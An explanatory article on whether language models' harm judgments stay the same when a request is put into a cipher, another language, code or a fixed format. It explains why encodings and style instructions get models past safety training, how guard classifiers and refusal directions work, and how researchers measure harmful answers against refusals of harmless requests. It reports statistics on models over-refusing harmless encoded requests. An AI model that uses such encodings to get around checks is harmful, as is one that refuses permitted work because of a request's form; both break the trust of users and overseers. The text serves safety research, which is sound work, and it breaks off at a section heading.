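# Keeping harm judgments stable when a request is translated into another form

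## How language models judge requests, and how a request can change form

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and to answer the rest. This requires a harm judgment, which is an assessment of whether fulfilling a request would do unacceptable harm. The refusal that may follow is a separate step. Most people write requests in ordinary language, or plaintext, but a capable model can also process requests written in code, formal notation, ciphers and dozens of languages. Re-expression means putting a request into another form while trying to keep what it asks for. A harm judgment is invariant if it stays the same when only the form changes.

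A cook's question, written six ways, shows how much the forms differ.

| Form | The request | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | How long should I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft? | Everything (the starting point) | Nothing |
| French | Combien de temps dois-je faire bouillir un œuf pour que le jaune reste coulant ? | The question, the speaker and the tone | The English words; "coulant" is closer to "runny" than to "soft" |
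| Simple cipher (each letter moved one place along the alphabet) | Ipx mpoh tipvme J cpjm bo fhh tp uif zpml tubzt tpgu? | Every letter, in recoverable form | Any recognizable word, until someone decodes it |
| Short program | `def boiling_minutes(food="egg", yolk="soft"): ...` | The inputs and the kind of result | The question; a reader must infer that the empty function needs filling in |
| Logical formula | Find t such that Boil(egg, t) → Firm(white) ∧ ¬Firm(yolk) | The link between time and result | The speaker, the tone and the word "soft" |
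| Form with fixed fields | task: boiling time; food: egg; yolk: soft; answer: number of minutes only | The facts of the case | The sentence, and any room in the answer for a remark |

Only the cipher is fully reversible. The formula must also specify that the white sets, because an egg boiled for zero minutes also has a yolk that is not firm. A reader of the English version would infer this from common sense. The versions also differ in how much familiar vocabulary they keep. The words "egg" and "yolk" appear in the program and the form but not in the cipher.

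Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why safety training fails, sorted changes of form roughly by the size of the unit that changes:

- Characters: letter-substitution ciphers, Morse code, digits or symbols in place of letters.
- Words: synonyms, or word games such as Pig Latin.
- The whole request: translation into another language. Programs and logical formulas fit here too, since the grammar of the entire request changes.
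- The answer: an unusual output format, such as JSON, a standard notation for labeled data fields.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, and so picks up languages, programming and common encodings. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically using human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. Safety training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

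A language model can misjudge a request by answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. The harmful-response rate, which research papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Against The Achilles' Heel* that studies count it differently. Some search the answer for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to grade the answer. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Lin and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's ordinary question about stopping a running program.

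Anthropic measured both on Fable 5.1, using requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without the extra safeguards used in its products. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), about 5.3 percent of the model's answers to harmful requests facilitated the harm, and it refused none of the harmless requests. On the company's consumer site, where every chat has a system prompt, the figures were about 0.5 percent and 0.3 percent. The grading was deliberately strict, and many flagged answers discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. Even so, the same trained model produced quite different rates depending on the text that came before the request.

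A refusal does not prove that the model recognized harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may refuse harmless and harmful requests alike when they are written in an unusual encoding.

### Where a harm judgment can happen

A company can screen a request before its main model reads it. The usual tool is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a request, an answer or both and decides whether to block. Claude Fable 5 worked this way at launch, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Classifiers checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. The user got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Such screens can flag harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's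 biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mostly to avoid flagging everyday questions such as how to read a lab result. A screen at this stage must also judge the request in whatever form it arrives, without an answer to examine.

The model itself can make the judgment as it processes the request. For every token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers commonly read in two ways.

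A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they carry. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The probe used the activations at the first token of that reasoning, and it ranked cases that ended in refusal above cases that ended in an answer 84 to 95 percent of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

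A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on requests it should refuse and on requests it should answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it suppresses refusal of harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing activations along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way.

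In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harmfulness separately from the refusal direction. They compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the answer, after the fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn. Activations for harmful requests that a model had accepted were close to those for refused harmful requests at the first position, but close to those for accepted harmless requests at the second. The researchers also appended a question to a harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a "harmfulness direction", taken from the first position, changed the model's reply from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents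 internally as harmless, or answer one that it represents as harmful.

A model's internal judgment of harm can also shift with the form of a request, even in plain English, which weakens the case for building a safeguard on it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and confirmed that harm and refusal are separate signals. But the harm signal weakened when they reworded requests or framed them persuasively. In every model, a classifier that only weighs words and word pairs ranked harm better than the monitor Zhao's group had built.

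A guard model can also judge the answer, reading it as the main model writes it and stopping the output if it is harmful. Answers can be disguised too, and some disguised answers make sense only alongside the request that set up the disguise. For that reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone and then reads the answer in batches, together with the conversation that produced it. The production version adds a probe that takes little compute, checks all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that takes more.

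### Two failures of safety training

In 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were the main models researchers tested, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. This is the standard explanation for why changing a request's form can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Wei and colleagues called one of them mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that safety training did not cover. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A large model probably sees enough Base64 in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably contains no such instructions, so the model never learns to refuse them. It responds, in their words, "but without safety considerations." The explanation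 applies only where the model understands the new form. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for cases in which the model misread the request or went off topic, and those cases are weak evidence about its safety training.

The other failure is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, an added instruction about the style of the answer can make the usual wording of a refusal unlikely. Safety training covers the harmful request, which may be stated openly in plain English, but another objective outweighs that training.

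Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, which scale doesn't change. Mismatched generalization might get worse, because a bigger model can read more forms of a request, and safety training may not expand to cover them. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they named safety-capability parity. The principle also applies to guard models, because a filter that cannot read a cipher will do little to stop harmful requests written in it from reaching a model that can.

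The two failures sometimes overlap. Wei and colleagues classed unusual output formats as mismatched generalization, but a demand for a fixed format is also an instruction that can compete with refusing. They had no access to the training data, so both mechanisms were hypotheses. In support, they reported that prompts based on the two ideas drew answers to more than 96 percent of the harmful requests they tried. Those models have since been retired, and current failure rates vary widely with the model and the form of the request.

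More recently, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced where understanding and refusal come from in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. By the end of pretraining, the directions that carry moral content had nearly reached their final pretrained position, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical. Post-training rotated them once and otherwise left them unchanged. But the finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor in the pretrained model. In this model at least, post-training built the refusal mechanism almost from scratch on top of existing understanding, as one would expect if mismatched generalization is right.

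### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training can get most of its effect by making a model likely to open with a refusal, while changing little after that opening. In their tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same requests. When they forced its answers to begin with refusal phrases like these, that share fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. This works because a model already learns in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun.

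The shortcut works because the probability of a whole harmful answer equals the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even when the second factor stays at one. To check whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared a safety-trained model's predictions with those of the same model before safety training, at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed much more in the first few tokens than later.

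The researchers traced the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers do not start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, those answers almost always open with a refusal, so the model gets little training on how to continue after a different start. The researchers retrained the Llama-2 chat model with examples of harmful answers that break off into a refusal, with little loss of general usefulness. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the original model went on to give harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, and the retrained model did so in 2.8 percent.

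Most of this concerns how an answer begins, so extending it to the form of the request is an inference, though a reasonable one. If refusal is largely a learned opening triggered by familiar-looking requests, a request that looks unfamiliar may not trigger it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) offers some support. Disabling the neurons most important for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but left its refusals largely intact, which suggests that refusing depends more on recognizing patterns than on working out consequences.

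Ri and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly have the same problem, even though they can think a request over first. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Newer training methods spread the effect of training further. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an explicit assessment before it decides, and the changes due to training extend across that assessment instead of being concentrated in the first words. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a change that persists deep into the answer. A separate test is needed to show whether a deeper effect also carries over to a request in another form.

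This raises three questions. The first is whether a harm judgment should stay the same when a request is expressed differently. That depends on whether the new version is still a request for the same thing, which is harder to determine than the egg example suggests. The second is whether judgments do stay the same in current models, and whether the answer differs between a cipher, a language, a program and a form. The third is what would keep judgments the same where they now change: broader training, decoding the request before judging it, or judging the answer instead.

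## When a re-expressed request is the same request

A harm judgment should carry over to a new form of a request only if the new form is still a request for the same thing. Researchers have formally defined this condition in at least two ways. One definition compares a model's behavior on two versions of a request. The other starts with a text that a company has forbidden and considers whether a disguised copy should be forbidden too.

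### Two formal definitions

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, write x for a request, T(x) for its re-expressed version and f for the model, so f(x) is the model's answer. The answer to a ciphered request may itself be in cipher, so they add an operator Π that puts all answers into a common form. For ciphered text, that means decoding it. A function A then scores alignment failure, which in their main tests means an unsafe answer. Their condition for invariance is:

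A(Π(f(x))) ≈ A(Π(f(T(x))))

Once both answers are in the same form, a model should fail about as much on the re-expressed request as on the original. A similar condition applies to U, the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks such as exam questions. A model that refuses every request written in cipher could meet the condition on harm but would fail the one on usefulness.

Li and colleagues treat these conditions as a target and measure how far models fall short of it. They average over many requests, which can hide changes in individual judgments. Suppose a model answers five harmful requests out of 100 in plaintext, and a different five when the same 100 are written in cipher. The failure rate is 5 percent both times, although the outcome has changed for ten requests. The conditions also cover only the model's answers, not the harm judgment behind them.

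*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that replaces any string of text the provider considers impermissible with a permissible one, such as a refusal. Suppose x is an impermissible string and g is an invertible transformation, such as encryption. Under the paper's definition, if the recipient knows the inverse, g⁻¹, the filter must also treat g(x) as impermissible, because the recipient can recover x from it exactly.

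Under the proviso, the same string of letters can be forbidden for a reader who can decode it and harmless gibberish for one who can't. A filter seldom has information about which ciphers a user can read, and Glukhov and colleagues derive an impossibility theorem from this limitation.

As worded, their definition covers only forbidden text, which must stay forbidden when transformed. But decoding is also an invertible transformation, so for a recipient who can both encode and decode, if the ciphered string is impermissible, its plaintext is too. A filter that blocked the ciphered egg question would have to block the plain one. For such recipients, the definition therefore also means that a harmless request must stay permitted when it is encoded.

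Invariance makes sense only for rules about meaning. Glukhov and colleagues contrast these with syntactic rules, which restrict the characters in a text, for example by banning a fixed list of words. A ciphered text can comply with such a ban and still express what the ban was meant to keep out.

### Why invertibility is not enough

Li and colleagues require T to be invertible, so that it discards no information, but they note that this alone does not guarantee preserved meaning. For example, a rule that swaps "hot" and "cold" wherever they appear is invertible, because applying it twice restores any text exactly. Yet it turns "Is this soup too hot to serve?" into "Is this soup too cold to serve?", an ordinary question about a different problem. A reader who knows about the swap can recover the original question, but a model without that information will answer the altered one, and any harm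 judgment will also be about the altered question.

A request can also keep its meaning through a change that is not invertible. For example, if a question about how long to boil an egg is translated into French and "soft" becomes "coulant", no rule recovers the English word, but the cook gets the same boiling time.

Li and colleagues therefore also require that the designer intend T to preserve a task's meaning, that the transformed text look unlike ordinary language, and that T be simple enough that the text does not become a puzzle to read. They then test experimentally whether T preserves meaning. If a model that has learned T still answers transformed exam questions correctly, it has evidently recovered their meaning.

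A practical test for harm judgments is whether an answer that fully satisfies one version of the request would also satisfy the other, once both are in a common form. The French egg question passes this test. The empty egg function passes if the sender only wants a number of minutes, but not if the sender wants a working program.

### The argument for invariance

The case for keeping the judgment fixed has two premises and a conclusion:

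1. Whether fulfilling a request does unacceptable harm depends on what the recipient can do with the answer.
2. Re-expressing the request leaves what the recipient can do with the answer unchanged.
3. So the harm judgment should not change.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and the system can read both versions.

Companies' own rules lend some support to the idea that harm depends on use. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using them to "facilitate critical and high severity harms". That standard concerns what the model helps someone do, with no exception for unusual wording.

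Nobody knows in advance what a recipient will do, so a harm judgment has to include a guess about how likely misuse is. The form of a request may be a clue.

### Form as evidence of intent

*Content filtering*, Microsoft's guide to the filters on its Azure AI service, lists asking a model for encoded output among "prompt attacks". In its example, a user wants to talk only in URL encoding, the notation that web addresses use for special characters. The example mentions no harmful subject.

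A hypothetical example shows when such suspicion is reasonable. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests on a sensitive subject are harmful, and that 10 percent of harmful senders use a cipher, compared with only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In both groups, 5 percent write in Portuguese.

| Requests (illustrative) | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
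| In cipher | 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| In Portuguese | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 99, and harmful senders are 100 times as likely as harmless ones to use a cipher. A cipher then raises the odds to 100 to 99. If both groups are equally likely to write in Portuguese, a request in Portuguese leaves the odds at 1 to 99.

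Whether to answer depends on how much damage the answer could do, as well as on how suspicious the sender seems. Suppose an answer would do 1 unit of good for a harmless sender, but a harmful sender could use it to do 20 units of damage. If there is a 1 percent chance that the sender is harmful, the expected damage is 0.2 and the expected benefit is 0.99, so the model should answer. At 50 percent, the expected damage is 10 and the expected benefit is 0.5, so it should refuse. But telling someone how long to boil an egg is safe however suspicious the sender seems. The use of a cipher can therefore justify refusing in a close case, but it isn't a reason to refuse every request written in cipher.

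The result also depends heavily on how many harmless people use ciphers. If 1 percent of them did, perhaps for fun or to test software, only about 9 percent of the ciphered requests would be harmful. In either case, 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests arrive in some other form.

Languages are a harder case than the Portuguese example suggests. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Ant Group's SingGuard team, 2026), a paper on guard models, notes that attackers use other languages to get past filters trained mostly on English. If 10 percent of harmful senders switched to a language that only 0.1 percent of harmless senders use, the numbers would be the same as for the cipher. The arithmetic alone would then justify suspicion of everyone who writes in that language.

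A request's language should not raise suspicion at all. Someone who writes in cipher can usually restate the question in plain words, but someone who knows only one language cannot switch to another and did not choose it to hide anything. Attackers would be using a language because filters work badly in it. Better filters would remove that reason, while added suspicion would penalize the language's speakers for the developers' failure.

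SingGuard's risk classification separates the technique behind a request from its objective, since one technique can serve many purposes. Disguising text through encoding or language counts as a technique. A guard built this way can record that a request is disguised without treating the disguise as proof of what the sender wants.

### When a program replaces a description

Changing the form of an answer can change what the recipient can do with it. A written description of how to sort 4,000 vacation photos into folders by date explains the steps, but the reader still has to carry them out or know how to automate them. A program sorts the photos in seconds, even for someone who doesn't understand how it works, and can be reused on the next 4,000. If the task were harmful, this reduction in the skill and time required could make the program much more dangerous than the description. Asking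 for a working program is therefore a different request from asking for a description, and judging it more strictly is consistent with invariance.

The thing requested matters here, regardless of how the question is written. A person can write a question like a program and want a one-sentence answer, or ask for working code in everyday English.

Glukhov and colleagues define a program's meaning as its behavior, which gives a clear standard: two programs are the same if they give the same outputs for every possible input. Renaming the photo sorter's variables or rewriting it in another programming language doesn't change its meaning, as long as the same photos end up in the same folders.

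Applying that standard is difficult. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect malicious software as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

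The same code can also do more when it goes to a different recipient. In the message format that OpenAI described in 2025, a model can address a message to a tool, such as a program that runs Python code. Code sent to the tool takes effect at once, instead of appearing as text for the user to read, so a judgment that the code is fine to show may not hold for running it. OpenAI told its models to take extra care where such effects are hard to reverse, as when a tool deletes a file.

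### Translating a text that the user supplies

Asking a question in French is different from asking for a translation into French. Someone who asks "Combien de temps dois-je faire bouillir un œuf ?" wants to know the number of minutes, but someone who writes "Put this into French: How long should I boil an egg?" wants a French sentence, so "six minutes" would be the wrong reply.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should by default follow instructions in the unquoted text of a user's message, but not instructions in quoted text. It should therefore treat a question asked in French as an instruction, and a sentence quoted for translation as text to translate.

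To judge a translation, a model should consider what the user gains from having the text in a new language. The gain is often small, because the user supplied the text. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Spec allowed models to transform user-supplied "restricted" content, which includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but not "prohibited" content, which covers only sexual content involving minors.

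The permission fits the premise that harm depends on what the recipient can do with the answer. The ban makes more sense if producing such material is wrong regardless of how anyone uses it. That makes the ban an exception to the premise, but the judgment should still be the same whatever form the request takes.

The current version of the Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with the earlier one and found the two "philosophically and practically similar", with the red lines unchanged. The distinction between restricted and prohibited text therefore probably still holds.

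A general permission to transform supplied text has a weakness, because the user may be unable to use the text in its original form. A cook who can't read Japanese gains a usable recipe when a model translates a Japanese one. In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, the model has supplied the inverse that the cook lacked. It does the same when it decodes text for a user who doesn't know the cipher. If a user probably cannot read a hazardous text, a model should judge translating it much as it would judge writing it from scratch.

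### Law, idiom and culture

Even a careful translation can change the meaning of a question. In most American states, a 16-year-old with a license may drive alone, but in Germany the minimum age for driving an ordinary car alone is 18. If a model answers "May I drive alone at 16?" with yes in English and no in German, it may be right both times, because each language suggests a different country.

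Translating an idiom literally can change how harmful a request looks. In French, "poser un lapin à quelqu'un", literally "to put down a rabbit for someone", means to stand someone up. A French speaker who uses the idiom to ask how to apologize for missing a date seems, in a word-for-word English translation, to have killed a pet.

In these cases, the translation has altered the request or left out part of its context, so they count against the premise that re-expression leaves the uses of an answer unchanged, but not against invariance itself. Once the writer adds the missing fact, as in "May I drive alone at 16 in Germany?", the answer should be the same in every language. Stating the country matters because language is a poor guide to location. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, and many people write in German from outside Germany.

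OpenAI's 2025 Spec also limited local adaptation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. Except where the law required it, localization could override only guidelines, the weakest level of rule, such as a default against swearing, so local custom could not loosen the stronger rules.

### Requests that a model cannot read

A model's behavior on harm can also be invariant because the model cannot use one form of the request. Before any extra training, GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful answers in Li and colleagues' tests, either in plaintext or in a simple substitution cipher. But its scores on three tests of ordinary ability fell from between 79 and 91 percent in plaintext to zero in the cipher. The model could not use the ciphered text at all, so the lack of harmful answers in the cipher is not evidence of how it judges harm.

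A model that cannot read a request has no harm judgment to preserve, and it should not invent one. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to be explicit when an instruction is beyond their abilities. The honest reply is to say that the model cannot read the text, and perhaps to ask for a plain version. A standard refusal would wrongly suggest that the model had found something harmful.

A system can be excused for misjudging a request only if the system as a whole cannot read it. Under the principle of safety-capability parity, a system that can answer a ciphered request should also be able to judge whether it is harmful. Researchers can check whether a system that refuses has understood the requests by measuring the harm gap, its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on matched harmless ones.

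### Which kinds of invariance survive

Let J(x) be how harmful a system judges a request x to be, from 0 to 1, and let T be a re-expression that keeps both what the request asks for and the context that matters. Two-sided invariance means J(T(x)) = J(x). This is the right standard for forms that people use for reasons unrelated to harm, such as human languages and data formats like JSON, which software often requires.

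One-sided invariance means that J(T(x)) ≥ J(x), so changing a request's form may raise suspicion but never lower it. It suits ciphers, where the choice of form can be evidence about the sender.

Bayes' rule alone would sometimes justify less suspicion of a form that harmful senders use less often than harmless ones, but leniency gives harmful senders a reason to switch to that form. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 2 percent of harmless senders use formal mathematical notation but only 0.2 percent of harmful ones do. Then 2 of the 1,982 requests in notation are harmful, or about 0.1 percent. Switching is easy, because a language model can do the rewriting. If half of the harmful senders switched to notation to benefit from the leniency, 500 of the 2,480 requests in notation would be harmful, or about 20 percent. Suspicion of ciphers does not backfire this way, because harmful senders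 who give up ciphers to avoid it end up using forms that a filter can read more easily.

One-sided invariance needs a limit, because a system that rates every ciphered request at 1 satisfies it. The added suspicion should reflect only what the form reveals about the sender, and the system should still weigh that suspicion against the damage the answer could do. Under that limit, the system answers the ciphered egg question.

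Both standards depend on the model understanding the request, and understanding comes in degrees. A model that understands only part of a ciphered request may still give a partly useful answer, and even part of a harmful answer can do damage. Developers should therefore test a model's harm judgment in any form in which it can give useful answers, even if it is much less capable in that form than in plain English.

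## Measuring whether refusal follows harm or form

Suppose a model refuses every request written in cipher, including a question about boiling an egg. If researchers test it with 100 harmful requests in cipher, it gets a perfect safety score. A model that decodes each request and refuses because it recognizes the harm gets the same score. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to send harmless requests in the same cipher.

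The harm gap is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a gap of 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything has a gap of 0.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal in plain English, using 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions. The researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacted to certain words instead of the meaning of the sentence. Over-refusal of encoded text needs its own test, because an encoding can hide the alarming words and can trigger refusals just by looking strange.

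Few researchers have run such a test. Zhang and colleagues checked 11 papers on re-expressed requests, and only one reported how often harmless re-expressed requests set off false alarms. The rate reached 40 percent for one model and one cipher. Wei and colleagues included only one harmless request in their 2023 study.

Guard models need the same check. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a guard model's false alarms on a set of Russian requests. The model flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless requests (1.6 percent) in their normal form, and 500 of 3,599 harmless requests (13.9 percent) whose text the developers had altered.

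### Four models under one encoding

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, one harmless request asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations, and its harmful counterpart asks for help with that kind of fraud. *JailbreakBench* notes that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a sensible model may not reach a gap of exactly 1.

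The main encoding replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look almost identical, so a person would read the text normally while a model receives different tokens. Each encoded request appeared in a short template that identified the encoding. A language model then judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Model | Plaintext: harmful refused | Plaintext: harmless refused | Plaintext: harm gap | Look-alike letters: harmful refused | Look-alike letters: harmless refused | Look-alike letters: harm gap |
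|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

In plaintext, Llama refused 92 of the 100 harmful requests and 10 of the 100 harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. With look-alike letters it refused 99 of each, so the gap was 0 and its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen's gap fell much less, from 0.81 (0.92 − 0.11) to 0.61 (0.91 − 0.30).

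A test that used only the encoded harmful requests would show refusal rates of 99 percent for Llama and 91 percent for Qwen, and would rank Llama as slightly safer. It would not measure the much larger difference on harmless requests, where Qwen refused 30 and Llama refused all but one.

Such a test would be even more misleading about Mistral. It refused 38 percent of harmful requests in plaintext and 91 percent with look-alike letters, which would make the encoding seem to improve safety. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 percent to 63 percent.

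Some of these differences could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering 100 encoded harmful requests each, the refusal rates typically spanned about 0.04. The real models' rates spanned 0.08, slightly more than chance would usually produce but too little to rank the models usefully. Their rates on encoded harmless requests spanned 0.69. The harm gap clearly fell for Llama, Qwen and Tülu, but Mistral's fall of 0.09 could be noise.

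The models refused nearly all the encoded harmful requests, so the reason for the smaller gaps is uncertain. The models may have distinguished less between harmful and harmless requests, or the encoding may have made them more likely to refuse any request, when the refusal rate on harmful ones had little room to rise. Either way, the score on harmful requests shows little about whether a model recognized harm.

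### Separating the template from the characters

The encoded requests differed from plaintext in their letters and in the template around them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues added a condition that put unaltered text in the same template. The change in the gap from plaintext to this condition is the effect of the template, and any further change once the letters are replaced is the effect of the characters. The figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

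| Model | Gap in plaintext | Gap with template and ordinary text | Gap with template and look-alike letters | Effect of template | Effect of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | +0.12 | −0.21 |

The template caused most of the decline in Llama's judgment. Llama refused 10 percent of the harmless requests in ordinary English and 83 percent when the template was added. The template barely affected Qwen, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 11 to 12 percent, and the altered letters caused nearly all of its decline. For Tülu, the template had a clear effect, but the effect of the altered letters was too small to distinguish from zero. For Mistral, the altered letters reduced the gap, while the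 template's apparent benefit could be due to chance.

Because the two causes differ, Llama would probably need training examples that pair a harmless request with an announcement about encoding, while Qwen would need training on altered text. The estimate for the template has a weakness, because the template in the added condition announces an encoding that isn't there, and a model may react to the false announcement as well as to the idea of encoded text.

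### A second encoding

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings, and only two passed both of their checks on more than one model. The checks required that the model could read the encoding and that the harm gap did not depend heavily on replies that merely copied the request. One of the two encodings used the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics.

The test with bold letters did not reproduce the first result. Llama refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18 instead of 0. Its complete failure to distinguish the two was therefore specific to this model with look-alike letters, not a general effect of encoding. Qwen's gap was 0.77, close to its plaintext figure. Mistral could not read the bold letters.

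Tülu had similar harm gaps under the two encodings, but it refused too much with look-alike letters and too little with bold ones. In the run that compared them, the gap was 0.42 with look-alike letters, where Tülu refused 93 percent of harmful requests and 51 percent of harmless ones. The gap was 0.38 with bold letters, where it refused 44 percent of harmful requests and 6 percent of harmless ones. The gap alone doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little, so researchers need to report both refusal rates alongside it.

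### Whether further training closes the gap

Researchers can follow the harm gap through Tülu 3's post-training because its developers published the model after each of three stages. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. In the third, it practices tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data helped prevent over-refusal.

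Zhang and colleagues ran their test on all three versions. From the first version to the last, refusals of harmless plaintext requests fell from 45 to 16 percent, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100 to 96 percent. The plaintext gap, which is the difference between these two rates, rose from 0.55 to 0.80.

With look-alike letters, refusals of harmless requests fell from 79 to 48 percent, and refusals of harmful ones from 99 to 94 percent. The gap between the two rates rose from 0.20 to 0.46, well beyond what chance would explain. It was still smaller than the plaintext gap by about as much at the end (0.80 − 0.46 = 0.34) as at the start (0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35), though the difference had grown to 0.50 after the second stage. The later training therefore helped with encoded requests, but no more than it helped with plain ones.

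A test with only encoded harmful requests would have missed this improvement. It would have shown refusals falling from 99 to 94 percent, which looks like a step backward but is too small a change to rule out chance.

A test with only encoded requests would have been misleading too. Before Zhang and colleagues had the plaintext figures, they saw refusals of encoded harmless requests fall from one training stage to the next and concluded that training was undoing the effect of the encoding. The plaintext figures showed that the model was refusing fewer harmless requests in general, so the researchers withdrew the claim.

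A larger harm gap does not mean that a model has become safer in every way. In the developers' own tests in plain English, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3 between the first and last stages, but its refusal rate on prompts written to talk it out of its rules fell from 88.3 to 62.0 percent.

### Unread requests and copied text

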